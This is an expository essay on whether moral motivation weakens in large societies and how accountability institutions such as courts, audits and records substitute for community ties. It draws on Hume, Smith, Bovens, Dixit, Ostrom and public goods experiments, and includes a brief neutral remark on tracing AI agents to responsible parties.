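# Moral Motivation in Large Societies and Institutions, and Accountability as a Substitute for Community Ties

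## What the question asks and the terms it needs

People in small communities keep promises, share work and respect each other's property because they care about one another, know that others will notice what they do, and expect to meet again. Philosophers, economists and political scientists have long asked how much of this lasts among strangers, and how far courts, records and inspections can replace personal acquaintance. The same question now arises about large companies and the software that acts on their behalf.

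The philosopher David Hume gave an early version of it in *Of the origin of government*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740). Two neighbours who own a meadow in common can agree to drain it, because each can easily tell what the other thinks and each sees that the whole project will stop if he doesn't do his part. A thousand owners cannot do this, because they would struggle to agree on so complicated a plan. They would struggle even more to carry it out, since each would look for an excuse to avoid the trouble and expense and leave the burden to the rest.

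Planning a drain for a thousand people would be hard even if they were all saints, so that difficulty is not a moral one. Shifting the burden onto others is a moral problem, although Hume's two neighbours need not be better people than the thousand. The drain fails if one of the two neighbours stays at home, but probably not if one of the thousand does. Economists later based formal models of group size on that difference.

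In Book V of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith explained moral conduct in terms of reputation, though he offered no figures. He wrote that a man of rank has to attend to his own conduct because a large society watches everything he does. A poor man is watched this way only in his village, where he has "a character to lose". In a great city nobody attends to his conduct, so he is very likely to neglect it himself and sink into vice. Smith thought the surest way to avoid this was to join a small religious sect, whose members would watch him to protect the sect's good name and could expel him. He considered expulsion a severe punishment even where it had no legal consequences. He found the morals of such sects remarkably orderly, and often unpleasantly strict.

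### Three claims that often run together

Both passages seem to support the statement that people behave worse in large societies. That statement can mean at least three things. On the weak-motive reading, the motive itself weakens, so a person cares less about doing right in a crowd of a thousand than in a group of five. On the lost-observation reading, he cares as much as ever, but fewer people see what he does or can punish him for it, so any good conduct that depended on their attention stops. On the narrow-circle reading, his concern is as strong as ever but never reached beyond family, friends and acquaintances, and a large society contains many more people outside that circle.

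Hume began by saying that people seldom look further than "their nearest friends and acquaintance". But his main explanation for injustice is that near things strike the imagination more forcefully than distant ones, so a small advantage today outweighs the damage that an unjust act does to public order later. He added that injustice spreads. Other people's cheating tempts me by its example and gives me a reason to cheat, since I would be the "cully" (dupe) of my own integrity if I alone held back. Someone who reasons like this may still want to do right, but he no longer trusts others to do their share.

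Smith's account is mostly about lost observation. His city-dweller comes to neglect his own conduct because nobody else attends to it. If that is correct, going unobserved for long enough also weakens the motive to behave well, and an hour-long experiment would not detect this.

To tell the readings apart, a researcher has to change one condition and hold the others constant. To test the weak-motive reading, the researcher would compare small and large groups, keeping choices private and recipients equally unfamiliar in both. Each contribution would also have to do the same amount of good, because a person who gives less in a large group may have judged, correctly, that the gift achieves less there. To test the lost-observation reading, the researcher would keep the group and the recipients the same and vary only whether others learn who did what. To test the narrow-circle reading, the researcher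 would keep choices private and change only the beneficiary, from a friend to a neighbour to someone in another town.

In Smith's example, a man who joins a sect stays in the same city but gains friends and a doctrine as well as a new audience. Men who join strict sects may also have been more orderly than their neighbours to begin with, so the example doesn't isolate the effect of being observed.

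The remedies also differ. If the motive weakens as numbers grow, it makes sense to break large bodies into smaller ones, or to give each person a task that visibly matters. If the problem is that people are no longer observed, institutions need records, names and inspections. Those measures would do little about a narrow circle, and could make it worse, because an official who answers only to his cousins and old colleagues will do them more favours the more closely they watch him. He needs a duty to people outside the circle and a judge who does not belong to it.

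Hume proposed a similar remedy. He argued that people cannot change their natures but can change their situation, by giving a few persons, the magistrates, a direct interest in seeing justice done. Magistrates have no stake in most of the disputes before them. Hume also explained why people would consent to this restraint. When a person thinks about what to do a year from now, neither option is close enough to tempt him, so he prefers the greater good and will accept in advance a rule that he would want to break when the time comes.

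The weak point in Hume's argument is its reliance on magistrates. He assumed that they are content with their position and impartial between most of their subjects, but he conceded that they share every human infirmity. He claimed only that government escapes these infirmities "in some measure", and how far it does depends on who can question the magistrates.

### The terms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) describes the basic phenomenon as follows: a person who judges an act right is ordinarily moved to do it, and her motivation shifts when her judgement does. This leaves open how strong the motivation is, which matters a great deal for a question about large societies. It is therefore more useful here to define moral motivation more strictly, as a person's readiness to do what they think is right even when it leaves them worse off and no one would punish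 them for not doing it. For example, a driver shows moral motivation in this sense if she scrapes a parked car on an empty street at night and leaves a note with her phone number.

This stricter sense takes a side on a point that philosophers have not settled. On the Humean theory of motivation, a belief motivates someone only alongside a desire, and the desire behind a moral act might be a wish to be well regarded by the neighbours. On that view, a villager who keeps her promises for this reason has a moral motive at home but loses it when she moves away, which makes the weak-motive and lost-observation readings hard to tell apart. Many philosophers reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a desire a person merely happens to have cannot explain why motivation follows moral judgement so reliably. Treating the wish for regard as an effect of observation keeps the two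 readings separate, whichever side is right about the psychology.

A community tie is a lasting relation between people who know each other, can observe each other and expect to meet again. Neighbours who hold each other's spare keys have such a tie. Commuters who have shared a railway carriage for years without speaking have only part of one, because they don't know each other.

A social norm is a rule of conduct, such as queueing for a bus, that people follow because they believe that others follow it and expect them to do the same. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, whose account appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), distinguishes empirical expectations, which are beliefs about what others do, from normative expectations, which are beliefs about what others think one ought to do. People prefer to follow a social norm only if they hold both. Brushing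 one's teeth is a habit rather than a social norm, since people would do it whatever their neighbours did. Hume's honest man who fears being the dupe has lost the empirical expectation that others will follow the rule.

Beliefs about other people can be wrong, and acquaintance is one way of correcting them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a study in which every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but the landlords guessed that only half of other landlords would be. When people misjudge each other this badly, a good norm could collapse, or a bad one persist, without any change in what anyone privately thinks is right. The entry also gives a reason not to overrate close ties. One hypothesis is that cooperative norms begin in close-knit groups, but they often spread far beyond them, and new norms sometimes form quickly among strangers.

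An institution is a set of standing rules and roles that outlasts the people in those roles. A society that rents out garden plots is an institution because its rule book, waiting list and post of treasurer all remain when the current treasurer moves away.

Accountability is a relation in which an actor must explain its conduct to someone who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. This follows the definition that Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, gave for public officials and agencies in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He called the party that hears the explanation the forum. In the garden society the forum is the annual meeting, where the treasurer presents the accounts, takes questions and can lose the post. Pinning the accounts to a noticeboard would provide the information a forum needs, but it would not be enough for accountability, because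 no one in particular would have the job of reading the figures and asking about them.

The term "accountability" grew out of bookkeeping. Bovens repeats an account that traces the idea to 1085, when William I required the property holders of England to give a count of what they owned. The word now mostly describes authorities answering to citizens, rather than subjects answering to a king.

For this question, the forum has to be another person or body. Bovens (2005) also allowed a "virtual" forum, such as God or conscience for a devout Christian, which fairly describes how some people experience duty. But if conscience counts as a forum, accountability and moral motivation become the same thing, and nobody can ask whether one makes up for a shortage of the other.

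In an audit, someone other than the actor checks the actor's conduct or records against a stated standard. In the garden society, a member from outside the committee compares the treasurer's figures with the receipts. Auditors often have no power to act on what they find. Bovens points out that many public audit offices can expose waste and suggest improvements but usually cannot enforce them, so parliament has to put pressure on the minister.

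Traceability means that an act can be connected to the person or organisation responsible for it. A sign-out sheet in the tool shed, for example, shows who last had the mower. Without the sheet, the members can meet and complain about the broken mower, but they don't know whom to question. *Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who says that accountability "involves establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility" as well as judging and sanctioning.

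### Replacing a motive and supporting it

An institution can make good conduct independent of good motives, or it can help people act on motives they already have. Machiavelli is usually cited for the first approach. In a translation by the economist Samuel Bowles, he wrote that laws make men good and that whoever founds a republic must assume all men are wicked. Aristotle, whom Bowles also cites, thought that a good legislator makes citizens good by habituating them. *The Moral Economy*, a Boston Review essay on Bowles's argument, adds that Aristotle's citizen also shares in deliberating and judging, so he is not only subject to policies that others make.

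Hume's meadow illustrates the difference. Suppose the thousand owners set up a drainage board. The board can tax them and hire labourers, so that it no longer matters whether any owner is willing to dig. Or it can draw up the plan, assign each owner a day and a stretch of ditch, and post a list of who has turned up. The plan helps people who were already willing. The list puts pressure on the reluctant and assures the willing that they are not digging alone, which answers Hume's worry about being the dupe. Someone who saw only the finished ditch could not tell which of these had produced it. But if the board closed, some of the owners who had dug together might carry on, while those who had only paid a tax would have no habit of digging to fall back on.

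Replacing a moral motive with an incentive can do harm if the incentive weakens the motive. An incentive affects conduct directly, by changing the costs and benefits of an act, and can also affect it indirectly, by strengthening or weakening motives such as altruism, reciprocity and ethical commitment. Economists have usually assumed that the effect of a fine or a subsidy does not depend on how public-spirited people are. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, surveyed fifty experiments and concluded that this assumption often fails. They found that incentives weakened such motives, an effect called crowding out, more often than they strengthened them.

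They use "substitutes" for crowding out, where incentives and social motives each have less effect the more there is of the other. In ordinary speech, a court substitutes for a watchful neighbour if it does the neighbour's job, whether people's moral motivation becomes stronger, becomes weaker or stays the same.

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes open with a recollection by the economist Thomas Schelling, who worked in the Executive Office of the President in the early 1950s. Friday meetings at the White House regularly ran until eight or nine in the evening, and the chairman would propose continuing the next morning. Nobody objected, because everyone felt that they and their work were important. Then the President ordered overtime pay for anyone who worked on a Saturday, and Saturday meetings virtually disappeared. The story suggests that payment spoiled the sense of importance, but it doesn't rule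 out the possibility that the staff were as willing as before and chairmen stopped calling the meetings because each one now cost money.

### Individuals, organisations and AI agents

Hume and Smith wrote mainly about individuals among strangers, and all three readings apply directly to such individuals. They are harder to apply to organisations. Bovens counts an organisation as an actor that can owe an account, but moral motivation is a readiness in a person, so it belongs to the organisation's members. Those members may have close ties to each other and none to the customers or citizens their work affects. They can therefore ignore outsiders as people in Smith's city ignored the poor man.

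An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out tasks over many steps with little human direction. Bovens's definition covers people and organisations, but not obviously AI agents. It is disputed whether such a system has anything that should be called moral motivation. A forum that wants to impose a fine has to look for a person or company behind the agent, and it can find one only if somebody has kept a record that connects the two.

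## How personal ties enforce norms, and what fails as a group grows

Hume's two neighbours drain their meadow because each can see whether the other turns up, and shirking has consequences. In a small community, people talk about a neighbour who shirks and treat him worse, and he may feel ashamed before anyone says a word to him. These forces change in different ways as a group grows. For instance, gossip weakens with distance, but a person can still feel ashamed in a city where nobody knows him.

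### From gossip to guilt

*How small-scale societies achieve large-scale cooperation* (Glowacki and Lew-Levy, 2022) reviews research on foragers, herders and small farmers who live without central institutions. Enforcement starts in childhood. Aka children in Central Africa told researchers that if they refused to babysit, their parents would withhold food, hit them, insult them or gossip about them. Adults who break a norm are rarely punished severely. They can expect gossip, criticism and avoidance, although the Enga of Papua New Guinea may fine serious offenders, and men who fail to do their part in a war may face physical punishment.

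Because of gossip, a villager who cheats one neighbour loses the help of that neighbour and of everyone else who hears about it. Gossip also spreads good reports. Martu hunters in Australia who shared meat generously had more partners to cooperate with, and men in Dominican villages who were known for helping others could gather larger work parties. These are correlations, so it may be that people with many friends find it easier to be generous.

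Guilt and pride come last in the sequence, after a person has internalised the norm. Glowacki and Lew-Levy cite a study of eight societies in which children's generosity came to match that of the adults around them by middle childhood, which suggests they had internalised the local norm by then. Someone who would feel guilty about cheating has moral motivation in the strict sense, but in a village it's hard to tell that motivation from fear of gossip.

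Most formal models of cooperation leave guilt out and ask how far self-interest would take people by itself.

### Meeting again, and being known

Suppose that when one person helps another, the helper loses 1 point and the person helped gains 4. If two people each have one chance to help the other, each does better by refusing, whatever the other does. Yet each gains 3 points if both help, and nothing if neither does. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

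Repetition changes the calculation. Let each of the two help until the other refuses once, and never help again after that. Refusing today saves 1 and costs 3 at every later meeting. The economist Avinash Dixit uses a convenient notation for such cases. In Dixit (2007), in *Economic Governance 2*, a set of lecture notes, H is what each player gets per round when both are honest, W is what a cheat gets from an honest partner, C is what each gets when both cheat, and r is the rate at which players discount the next round, both because they are impatient and because they may not survive to play it. Honesty then pays if

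W − H < (H − C) / r.

The left side is the gain from cheating once, and the right side is the present value of everything the cheat loses later. With the numbers above, W is 4, H is 3 and C is 0, so a player does better by being honest as long as r is below 3. If the players are perfectly patient and the only risk is that they never meet again, the condition becomes p > c/b, where p is the chance of another meeting, c the cost of helping and b the benefit. With these numbers, p must exceed one quarter.

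Meeting this condition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, because refusing is still each person's best response if they expect the other to refuse. Close ties also enforce whatever norms a village has, good or bad. Boyd, Schonmann and Vicente (2014), in *Hunter–Gatherer population structure and the evolution of contingent cooperation*, point out that repeated dealings combined with rewards and punishments can stabilise "virtually any behavior", including ruthless spite.

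In a larger population two people may never meet twice, and nobody can remember how everyone else behaved. Indirect reciprocity is one way around this problem. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring*, showed that natural selection can favour individuals who help those who have helped others, even if they never meet again. According to *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*, direct reciprocity relies on one person's memory of a partner, while indirect reciprocity relies on the group's memory.

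The biologist Martin Nowak's rule for indirect reciprocity is q > c/b, where q is the chance of knowing a partner's record, c is what the helper gives up, and b is what the recipient gains. *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes* sets out the payoffs from which the rule follows. Suppose everyone helps a partner unless they know that the partner is a cheat. A person who helps earns b − c from each exchange. A person who never helps receives b only from partners who don't know their record, so they earn (1 − q)b on average. A person does better by helping if b − c > (1 − q)b, which simplifies to q > c/b. The rule for two people who meet repeatedly has the same form, but with the chance that they will meet again in place of q.

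Group size enters through q. Imagine that each person can keep track of 150 other people's records and meets partners at random from a population of N. Then

q = 150 / (N − 1).

With b = 4 and c = 1, q must exceed one quarter, so cooperation holds up to about 600 people. In a town of 10,000, q is about 0.015, and helping is in the helper's interest only if the benefit is about 67 times the cost. In a city of a million, the benefit would have to be more than 6,600 times the cost. Many ordinary acts of decency, such as returning a lost glove, have a far lower ratio of benefit to cost.

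The figure of 150 is known as Dunbar's number, after the anthropologist Robin Dunbar, who plotted the group sizes of primate species against the relative size of their neocortex, the outer part of the brain, and extended the line to humans. Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind (2021), in *‘Dunbar's number’ deconstructed*, repeated the exercise with larger datasets and two statistical methods. One method gave average group sizes between 69 and 109, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4 to 520. The other gave 16 to 42, with an interval of 2 to 336. They concluded that naming a single number is futile. In the example above, the largest group that can cooperate is about four times the number of people each member can keep track of, so the wider interval would put the limit between 16 and about 2,080 people.

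Some evidence for 150 comes from people rather than monkeys. *Structure and function in human and primate social networks* lists counts of people's actual contacts, taken from Christmas card lists, wedding guest lists, phone records and similar sources, with an overall average of about 154. *Why friendship and loneliness affect our health*, published four years after the critique, still gives a natural group size of about 150. Lindenfors and colleagues reply that other researchers have counted groups of very different sizes. None of these counts measures quite what the formula needs. My Christmas card list, for example, may leave out a shopkeeper I know to be honest and include cousins whose business dealings I know nothing about. So 150 is only a placeholder here. It is less reliable than the general result that, if memory is fixed and partners are random, the benefit that cooperation requires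 grows in proportion to the population.

### A village with a rule book

Real villages use formal rules as well as memory. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom compared communities that had managed shared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation canals, some successfully for centuries and others with poor results. One of the successful cases was Törbel, a Swiss mountain village of about 600 people. Its residents signed articles in 1483 to regulate the alpine pasture, the forests and the waste land. An outsider who bought land in the village did not gain any right to the common pasture. A rule of 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows up the mountain in summer than he could feed through the winter.

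The winter rule was easy to check because everyone in the village could see a family's hay and cowshed. Villagers also counted the cows as the herd went up, since the count determined how much cheese each family would receive in the autumn. A local official fined those who exceeded their quota and kept half of each fine, so he had a reason to check for violations.

Ostrom drew eight design principles from cases like this. The resource has clear boundaries, and so does the group allowed to use it. The rules suit local conditions, and what people take is related to what they contribute. Most people affected by the rules can help change them. Monitors are users themselves or answer to the users. Penalties start small and rise with repeated or serious offences. Users can settle disputes locally at low cost. Outside authorities accept the users' right to organise. In larger systems, small groups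 operate within bigger ones, each with its own tasks.

Several of these raise q by means other than acquaintance. A boundary determines whose record matters, and a paid monitor collects it. Törbel therefore had fairly formal accountability while it was still small enough for everyone to know everyone. Because personal ties and official rules worked together there, we can't tell from her case how well either would have worked without the other.

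### What weakens as numbers rise

Information thins out first, and the formula probably understates the problem, because people have to agree about a person's record as well as know it. Kessinger, Tarnita and Plotkin (2022), in *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment*, modelled a population whose members share all their gossip, then split it into two equal groups that each formed their own opinion of everyone. Members followed a strict norm under which a person earns a good name by refusing to help someone of bad standing and loses it by helping. When the recipient gained twice what the helper gave up, and rates of error were small, the split cut the rate of cooperation from 0.93 to 0.71. With three or more groups, cooperation fell further and eventually became unstable. It fell because a person who refuses to help someone her own group regards as a cheat looks like a cheat herself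 to a group that thinks well of him. Dividing the population made little difference under a more forgiving norm, which lets people keep their good name however they treat a disreputable person. The damage is also smaller if people deal mostly within their own group.

Even with perfect information, each member's stake in the result may shrink as a group grows, as the economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose an owner gives up 1 to dig for a day on Hume's meadow, which adds 4 to the meadow's value, and the owners share that gain equally. With two owners, the one who digs gets back 2, so he will dig even if he cares about nobody else. With five, he gets back 0.8, so a selfish owner stays at home. With a thousand, he gets back 0.004. An owner who counted his neighbours' gains along with his own would compare the full 4 with the 1 he gives up, and would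 dig however many owners there were.

Olson allowed for an exception. If one owner holds 30 per cent of the meadow, his own return from a day's digging is 1.2, and he may do the work alone while the small owners benefit without digging. The argument also assumes that each member's share of the benefit shrinks as the group grows. This is true of a pasture but much less true of a flood wall, which protects each house fully however many others stand behind it. Each householder may still wait for somebody else to build the wall.

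Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson found in a 1988 paper that reciprocity rarely sustains cooperation in sizable groups, though it does between two neighbours. In a pair, a person who stops helping hurts only the cheater. If one of forty owners of a meadow stops digging because three others stayed at home, he also punishes the thirty-six who came.

In 2014, Boyd and colleagues returned to the problem with a more realistic model of foragers, who live in bands within a larger population that shares a language. Cooperators in the model contribute in the first round and continue if enough others contributed in the previous round. In bands of ten, with a threshold of three, this habit could spread after a modest number of rounds even if it started out rare, provided that people in the wider population were related closely enough. In bands of forty, with a threshold of ten, it took a very large number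 of rounds when relatedness was low. If the benefit was only twice the cost, no number of rounds was enough.

A cooperator with a low threshold, who continues when only a few others contribute, ends up in a minority among people who don't contribute at all, while one with a high threshold, who insists that nearly everyone contribute, hardly ever gets started. The payoffs in these models are numbers of surviving children, so the models explain how a disposition could have evolved but bear only indirectly on what the owners of a meadow will do.

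Punishing the individual offender avoids hurting the innocent, and Boyd and colleagues think it explains high rates of cooperation better than reciprocity does. But a villager who reports a thief makes an enemy, while the whole village benefits, so Olson's argument applies to punishing as it does to digging. Punishing can take little effort in a small place, where people can avoid a man or talk about him, but finding and confronting a stranger takes more. Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003), in *The evolution of altruistic punishment*, note that in both laboratory and field data, people punish even those they will never meet again. These punishers have nothing to gain later, so a group that depends on them is relying on something beyond self-interest.

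Foragers have also cooperated on a larger scale than the simplest models allow. Glowacki and Lew-Levy describe communal hunts using drivelines dozens of kilometres long, which took hundreds of people to build, and wars in which hundreds fought, many of them unrelated. None of these societies had a central authority. This evidence counts against any firm limit in the low hundreds of people, but it doesn't establish whether punishment, reputation, shared norms or some mixture sustained the cooperation.

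Easy exit weakens enforcement in two ways. A person who can leave tomorrow has less to lose from a quarrel today, so p falls, and he may arrive somewhere else without a record, so q falls too. The economist Dani Rodrik, writing in Cato Unbound, an online magazine of debates, concluded from Ostrom's case studies that self-enforcing arrangements work well only where the area is clearly limited and membership is fixed. Törbel's rule against outsiders fits this. Forager bands fit less well, since many of their members change camp several times a year and still share food with non-kin. But they mostly move among people who know them or know of them, so mobility seems to do less harm when people can learn a newcomer's reputation.

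### Dixit's traders on a circle

The stylised example assumed that people meet at random, but they deal mostly with those nearby, and news travels most easily over short distances. A large population might therefore still consist of many overlapping neighbourhoods in which everyone behaves well. Dixit (2003) tested this with a model in *Trade Expansion and Contract Enforcement*, which he developed in chapter 3 of his book *Lawlessness and Economics*.

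In the model, traders are evenly spaced around a circle, and the distance between them can be geographic, economic or social. In each of two periods, every trader meets a random partner, who is more likely to be near than far. Distant partners are worth more because they have different things to sell. In the first period, each pair plays a prisoner's dilemma. If a trader cheats, his next partner may hear about it and treat him worse, but a partner farther from the victim is less likely to hear. Honesty is self-enforcing when the gain from cheating is smaller than the loss a trader expects it to cause him in the second period.

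If the circle is small enough, all traders deal honestly with each other. The critical size is the largest at which this holds. At that size, a trader is indifferent between cheating his most distant partner, who is directly across the circle, and dealing honestly with him.

If the circle grows by adding people at the bottom, two traders, one on the left and one on the right, now sit as far from the top as the bottom trader used to, with the newcomers between them. If the trader at the top cheats the one on the left, the one on the right may never hear about it. On the smaller circle, only one trader sat at that distance, and he was bound to know because he was the one cheated. The trader at the top therefore risks less by cheating on the larger circle. The newcomers add to the risk, because they are valuable future partners and some of them will hear the news. Dixit calculated that for plausible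 values the first effect is larger.

Once the circle grows past the critical size, the distance within which traders deal honestly shrinks. Some pairs who were honest with each other in the smaller circle begin to cheat, although they are no farther apart than before. As the circle grows without limit, this distance falls towards a fixed minimum. If news fades quickly with distance, the honest distance reaches zero while the circle is still finite.

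Dixit also gives a formula for the average gain per trader when honesty extends to distance X on a circle with half-circumference L:

V = [α / (α − θ)] × [1 − e^(−(α − θ)X)] / [1 − e^(−αL)].

Here α measures how strongly meetings favour near neighbours, θ measures how fast the gain from trade rises with distance, and α is greater than θ. In an invented example, α = 2, θ = 1 and the critical L is 1. At that size everyone is honest and V is 1.46. If the circle grows to L = 3 and the honest radius shrinks to 0.8, V falls to 1.10.

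An outside enforcer, such as a court, could make all trade on the larger circle honest, which would raise V to 1.91 before costs. If enforcement costs each trader 0.3, each nets 1.61, and everyone is better off than in the small community. If it costs 0.6, each nets 1.31. Traders should still want the court, since they get only 1.10 without it, but they would have been better off in the small community. Dixit jokingly calls this possibility an "anti-globalization theorem". Traders are often worst off in mid-sized communities, which have outgrown self-enforcement but are still too small to justify the cost of a court.

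Spreading a court's fixed costs over more people strengthens the case for courts in large groups. Rodrik quotes a later passage by Dixit, who wrote that a system based on relationships has "low fixed costs, but high and rising marginal costs". Friends of friends can vouch for the first few partners with almost no effort, but each additional partner is less well connected, harder to ask about and harder to draw into a boycott. A legal system takes a lot of work to set up, but little more to cover another stranger. Suppose that checking the first partner through acquaintances takes a hundredth of an hour, the second two hundredths and so on, while a court takes 5,000 hours to establish and one hour per partner after that. For 100 partners, personal checks take about 50 hours and the court 5,100. For 2,000 partners, the checks take about 20,000 hours and the court 7,000. The two totals are equal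 at roughly 1,100 partners.

Dixit acknowledges that the model does not explain how a society gets from one system to the other. It compares circles of different sizes, each in a settled state. Somebody has to pay for the first courthouse, and since everyone can use it, each trader may prefer to wait for the others to pay.

### Can self-government reach further?

In *Anarchy Unbound*, the economist Peter Leeson argued that people often create order without a state, and pirates were among his examples. Crews in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries wrote articles that fixed the shares of booty and the compensation for injuries. They elected their captains, and elected a quartermaster to settle disputes and keep the captain in check. In reply, Rodrik asked whether this would have lasted if there had been millions of pirates, free to join a competing group mid-voyage. The example is also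 weaker evidence for personal ties than it may seem, because a pirate ship had no government but its written rules and elected officers provided a good deal of accountability.

In his reply, Leeson conceded that reputation works poorly in large groups, since it is hard to tell a whole society who the cheats are. He proposed keeping cheats out beforehand instead. *Social Distance and Self-Enforcing Exchange*, his fuller treatment, draws on trade between groups in precolonial Africa. A trader who wanted to deal with strangers adopted their religious practices, followed their customs on land or submitted to their community's rules. This was worth the trouble for someone who planned to trade honestly for years, but not for someone who planned to cheat and leave.

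The earlier numbers show how this could work. Suppose adopting the strangers' customs costs 5. An honest trader earns 3 per exchange and recovers the cost by the second one. A cheat who earns 4 once loses money, but a newcomer who could cheat twenty people before anybody compared notes would gladly pay 5. Leeson claims that signalling works at any scale, but a signal like this reliably separates honest traders from cheats only if a cheat loses access soon after his first offence, which requires the host community to share information about him. Signalling can therefore extend reputation to outsiders, but it is less clear that it can replace reputation.

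Leeson's largest example is international trade, which approached a quarter of world output when he wrote and takes place without a world government. Rodrik had pointed out that national courts often enforce the decisions of private arbitrators. Leeson answered that the main treaty providing for this dates only from 1958, when trade was already large and growing, and that by one estimate traders comply voluntarily with 90 per cent of the awards of the International Chamber of Commerce. The dates show that large-scale trade developed before the treaty. The compliance figure is much weaker evidence, because traders who know that a court could seize their goods have a good reason to pay "voluntarily". The two also exchanged charts relating national income to the size or activity of government, but such correlations can't establish which causes which.

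Bruce Benson, another economist in the exchange, questioned whether self-government has to scale up. He argued in Cato Unbound's *Polycentric Governance* that small communities can link together instead. Each keeps its own rules, and a board drawn equally from two groups, or an arbitrator both accept, settles disputes between their members. If a member fails to pay an outsider, his group pays for him, and he then owes his neighbours, who can boycott him. An outsider can therefore deal with a member he doesn't know, as long as he knows that the member's group honours its debts.

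This greatly reduces how much anyone has to remember. If the town of 10,000 is divided into a hundred groups of a hundred, a resident who wants to deal safely with everybody has to know the records of 99 fellow members and 99 other groups, which makes 198 records instead of 9,999. Ostrom's last principle, small groups inside bigger ones, has a similar logic.

Benson himself acknowledges some limits. Groups with very different norms may find that learning about each other takes too much effort, and a cheat may run home to the protection of his own group unless the groups have agreed on surety beforehand. Another difficulty, from Kessinger and colleagues' model, is that groups that keep separate opinions may disagree about who behaved badly. Benson's first reply to Leeson also complicates Rodrik's point about exit. Benson argues there that the freedom to leave with one's wealth protects people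 from whoever enforces the rules, because an extortionist gains little from victims who can go elsewhere. A community that stops cheats from leaving also traps anyone who wants to escape a bully.

Groups that stand surety for their members have already moved some way from acquaintance to accountability. Adding courts may weaken the cooperation they already had. In Dixit's lecture notes, two partners who keep their promises because they fear losing each other's business will fear it less if a court would enforce a second-best contract after a quarrel. When a breach left them with nothing in the helping example, cooperation required a better than one-in-four chance of meeting again. It requires better than one in two if a formal contract would still give each of them 2 per round, and better than two in three if it would give them 2.5. This differs from crowding out because the partners' motives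 don't change, though an observer who saw only the broken promises could easily confuse the two. Masten and Prüfer (2014) added courts to a model of this kind and also found that their existence made community enforcement less effective, even though community sanctions extended the range of dealings that courts could support.

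## What experiments find about group size and conduct toward strangers

The models above assume that traders and helpers are self-interested, so the models show how cooperation among strangers can fail, but not how often. Experimenters measure how often it fails by giving people money that they can keep or share. The players are usually anonymous and often meet only once, so those who share probably aren't doing it because they fear their neighbours or hope for a favour in return.

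### How much good a contribution does

Most of the evidence on group size comes from the public goods game. Each player receives some money and privately decides how much of it to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool and divides it equally among all the players, including those who put in nothing. The marginal per capita return is the amount each player gets back for every euro that anyone contributes. If it is 50 cents and four people play, someone who contributes a euro loses 50 cents, while the other three gain 50 cents each. A selfish player therefore gives nothing, although all four would double their money if everyone gave everything.

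An experimenter can enlarge this group in two ways. If each player's return stays at 50 cents and forty people play, a contributed euro produces 20 euros in total, and the giver still loses 50 cents. If the total stays at 2 euros, each player gets only 5 cents, and the giver loses 95. Olson's argument about large groups concerns the second case. Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, found that larger groups did worse when the return fell as the group grew.

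Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994, *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*) ran a public goods game with groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100 players. When the return on contributions was the same, the large groups gave at least as much as the small ones. In most of the sessions, though, students made their decisions over several days and played for extra course credit instead of cash. One group of forty played for cash in a single sitting, and each player received only 3 cents for every euro contributed. Contributions fell to about 5 per cent of the money by the fifth round and to nothing by the tenth. This is much as Olson would have expected, but the result comes from only one group.

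*Public good provision by large groups* (Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues, 2019) reports experiments that linked laboratories at four German universities so that up to 100 students could play together for cash. A total of 2,840 students took part, and a silent video link showed them that the other players were real. In the groups of 60 and 100, each euro contributed returned only 2 or 4 cents to each player, so a contributor lost nearly all of it. These groups still gave much as small groups with a far higher return did. In the groups of eight, where the return was 25 cents, contributions fell from about 40 per cent of players' money to around 13 per cent by the tenth round. A common explanation is that many people are willing to give only while others do, which was Hume's worry about being the dupe.

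Groups of 100 also gave more than groups of 60 at the same return, and cutting each player's return on a contributed euro from 4 cents to 2 reduced contributions sharply. Weimann and colleagues think that people cooperate when the shared advantage is obvious. They measure that advantage by the gap between the return and 1/N, the return at which a contribution produces exactly what it costs. With 60 players, this break-even return is 1.67 cents. At 2 cents, a contributed euro produces €1.20 for the group, a net gain of 20 cents. At 4 cents it produces €2.40, a net gain of €1.40. A change that looks trivial to the individual therefore makes the group's net gain seven times as large, so it isn't surprising that people who care about the group give more.

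Barcelo and Capraro (2015) tested both ways of enlarging a group in *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas*. They recruited Americans online, excluded those who misunderstood the rules, and had everyone play only once. In the first experiment, 128 people each received 10 cents and played in a group of either four or forty. The return was 0.5 in both. People gave an average of 3.9 cents in groups of four and 6.9 cents in groups of forty. The share who gave nothing was 48 per cent in the smaller groups and 21 per cent in the larger ones.

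In one experiment, a player could give up 10 cents to create 30 cents for the others, which went entirely to the partner in a pair or was split among the other ten players in a group of eleven, at 3 cents each. Of the 75 people playing in pairs, 41 per cent gave up the money, compared with 26 per cent of the 78 people in groups of eleven.

The second experiment is close to the test that the weak-motive reading needs. Choices were private, the recipients were strangers in both conditions, and the gift was worth 30 cents in total whatever the group's size, yet fewer people gave in the larger group. The difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), and it may have another explanation, since a person may care about giving one stranger 30 cents but see little point in giving ten strangers 3 cents each. Barcelo and Capraro also cite a study of repeated games that held the costs and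 benefits constant while the group grew from two to five. Pairs cooperated more than groups of three, but groups of three cooperated no more than groups of four or five. If moral motivation faded steadily as numbers rose, cooperation should have kept falling. The drop from two to three could instead come from repetition, since a player in a pair can withhold help from a cheat without hurting anyone else.

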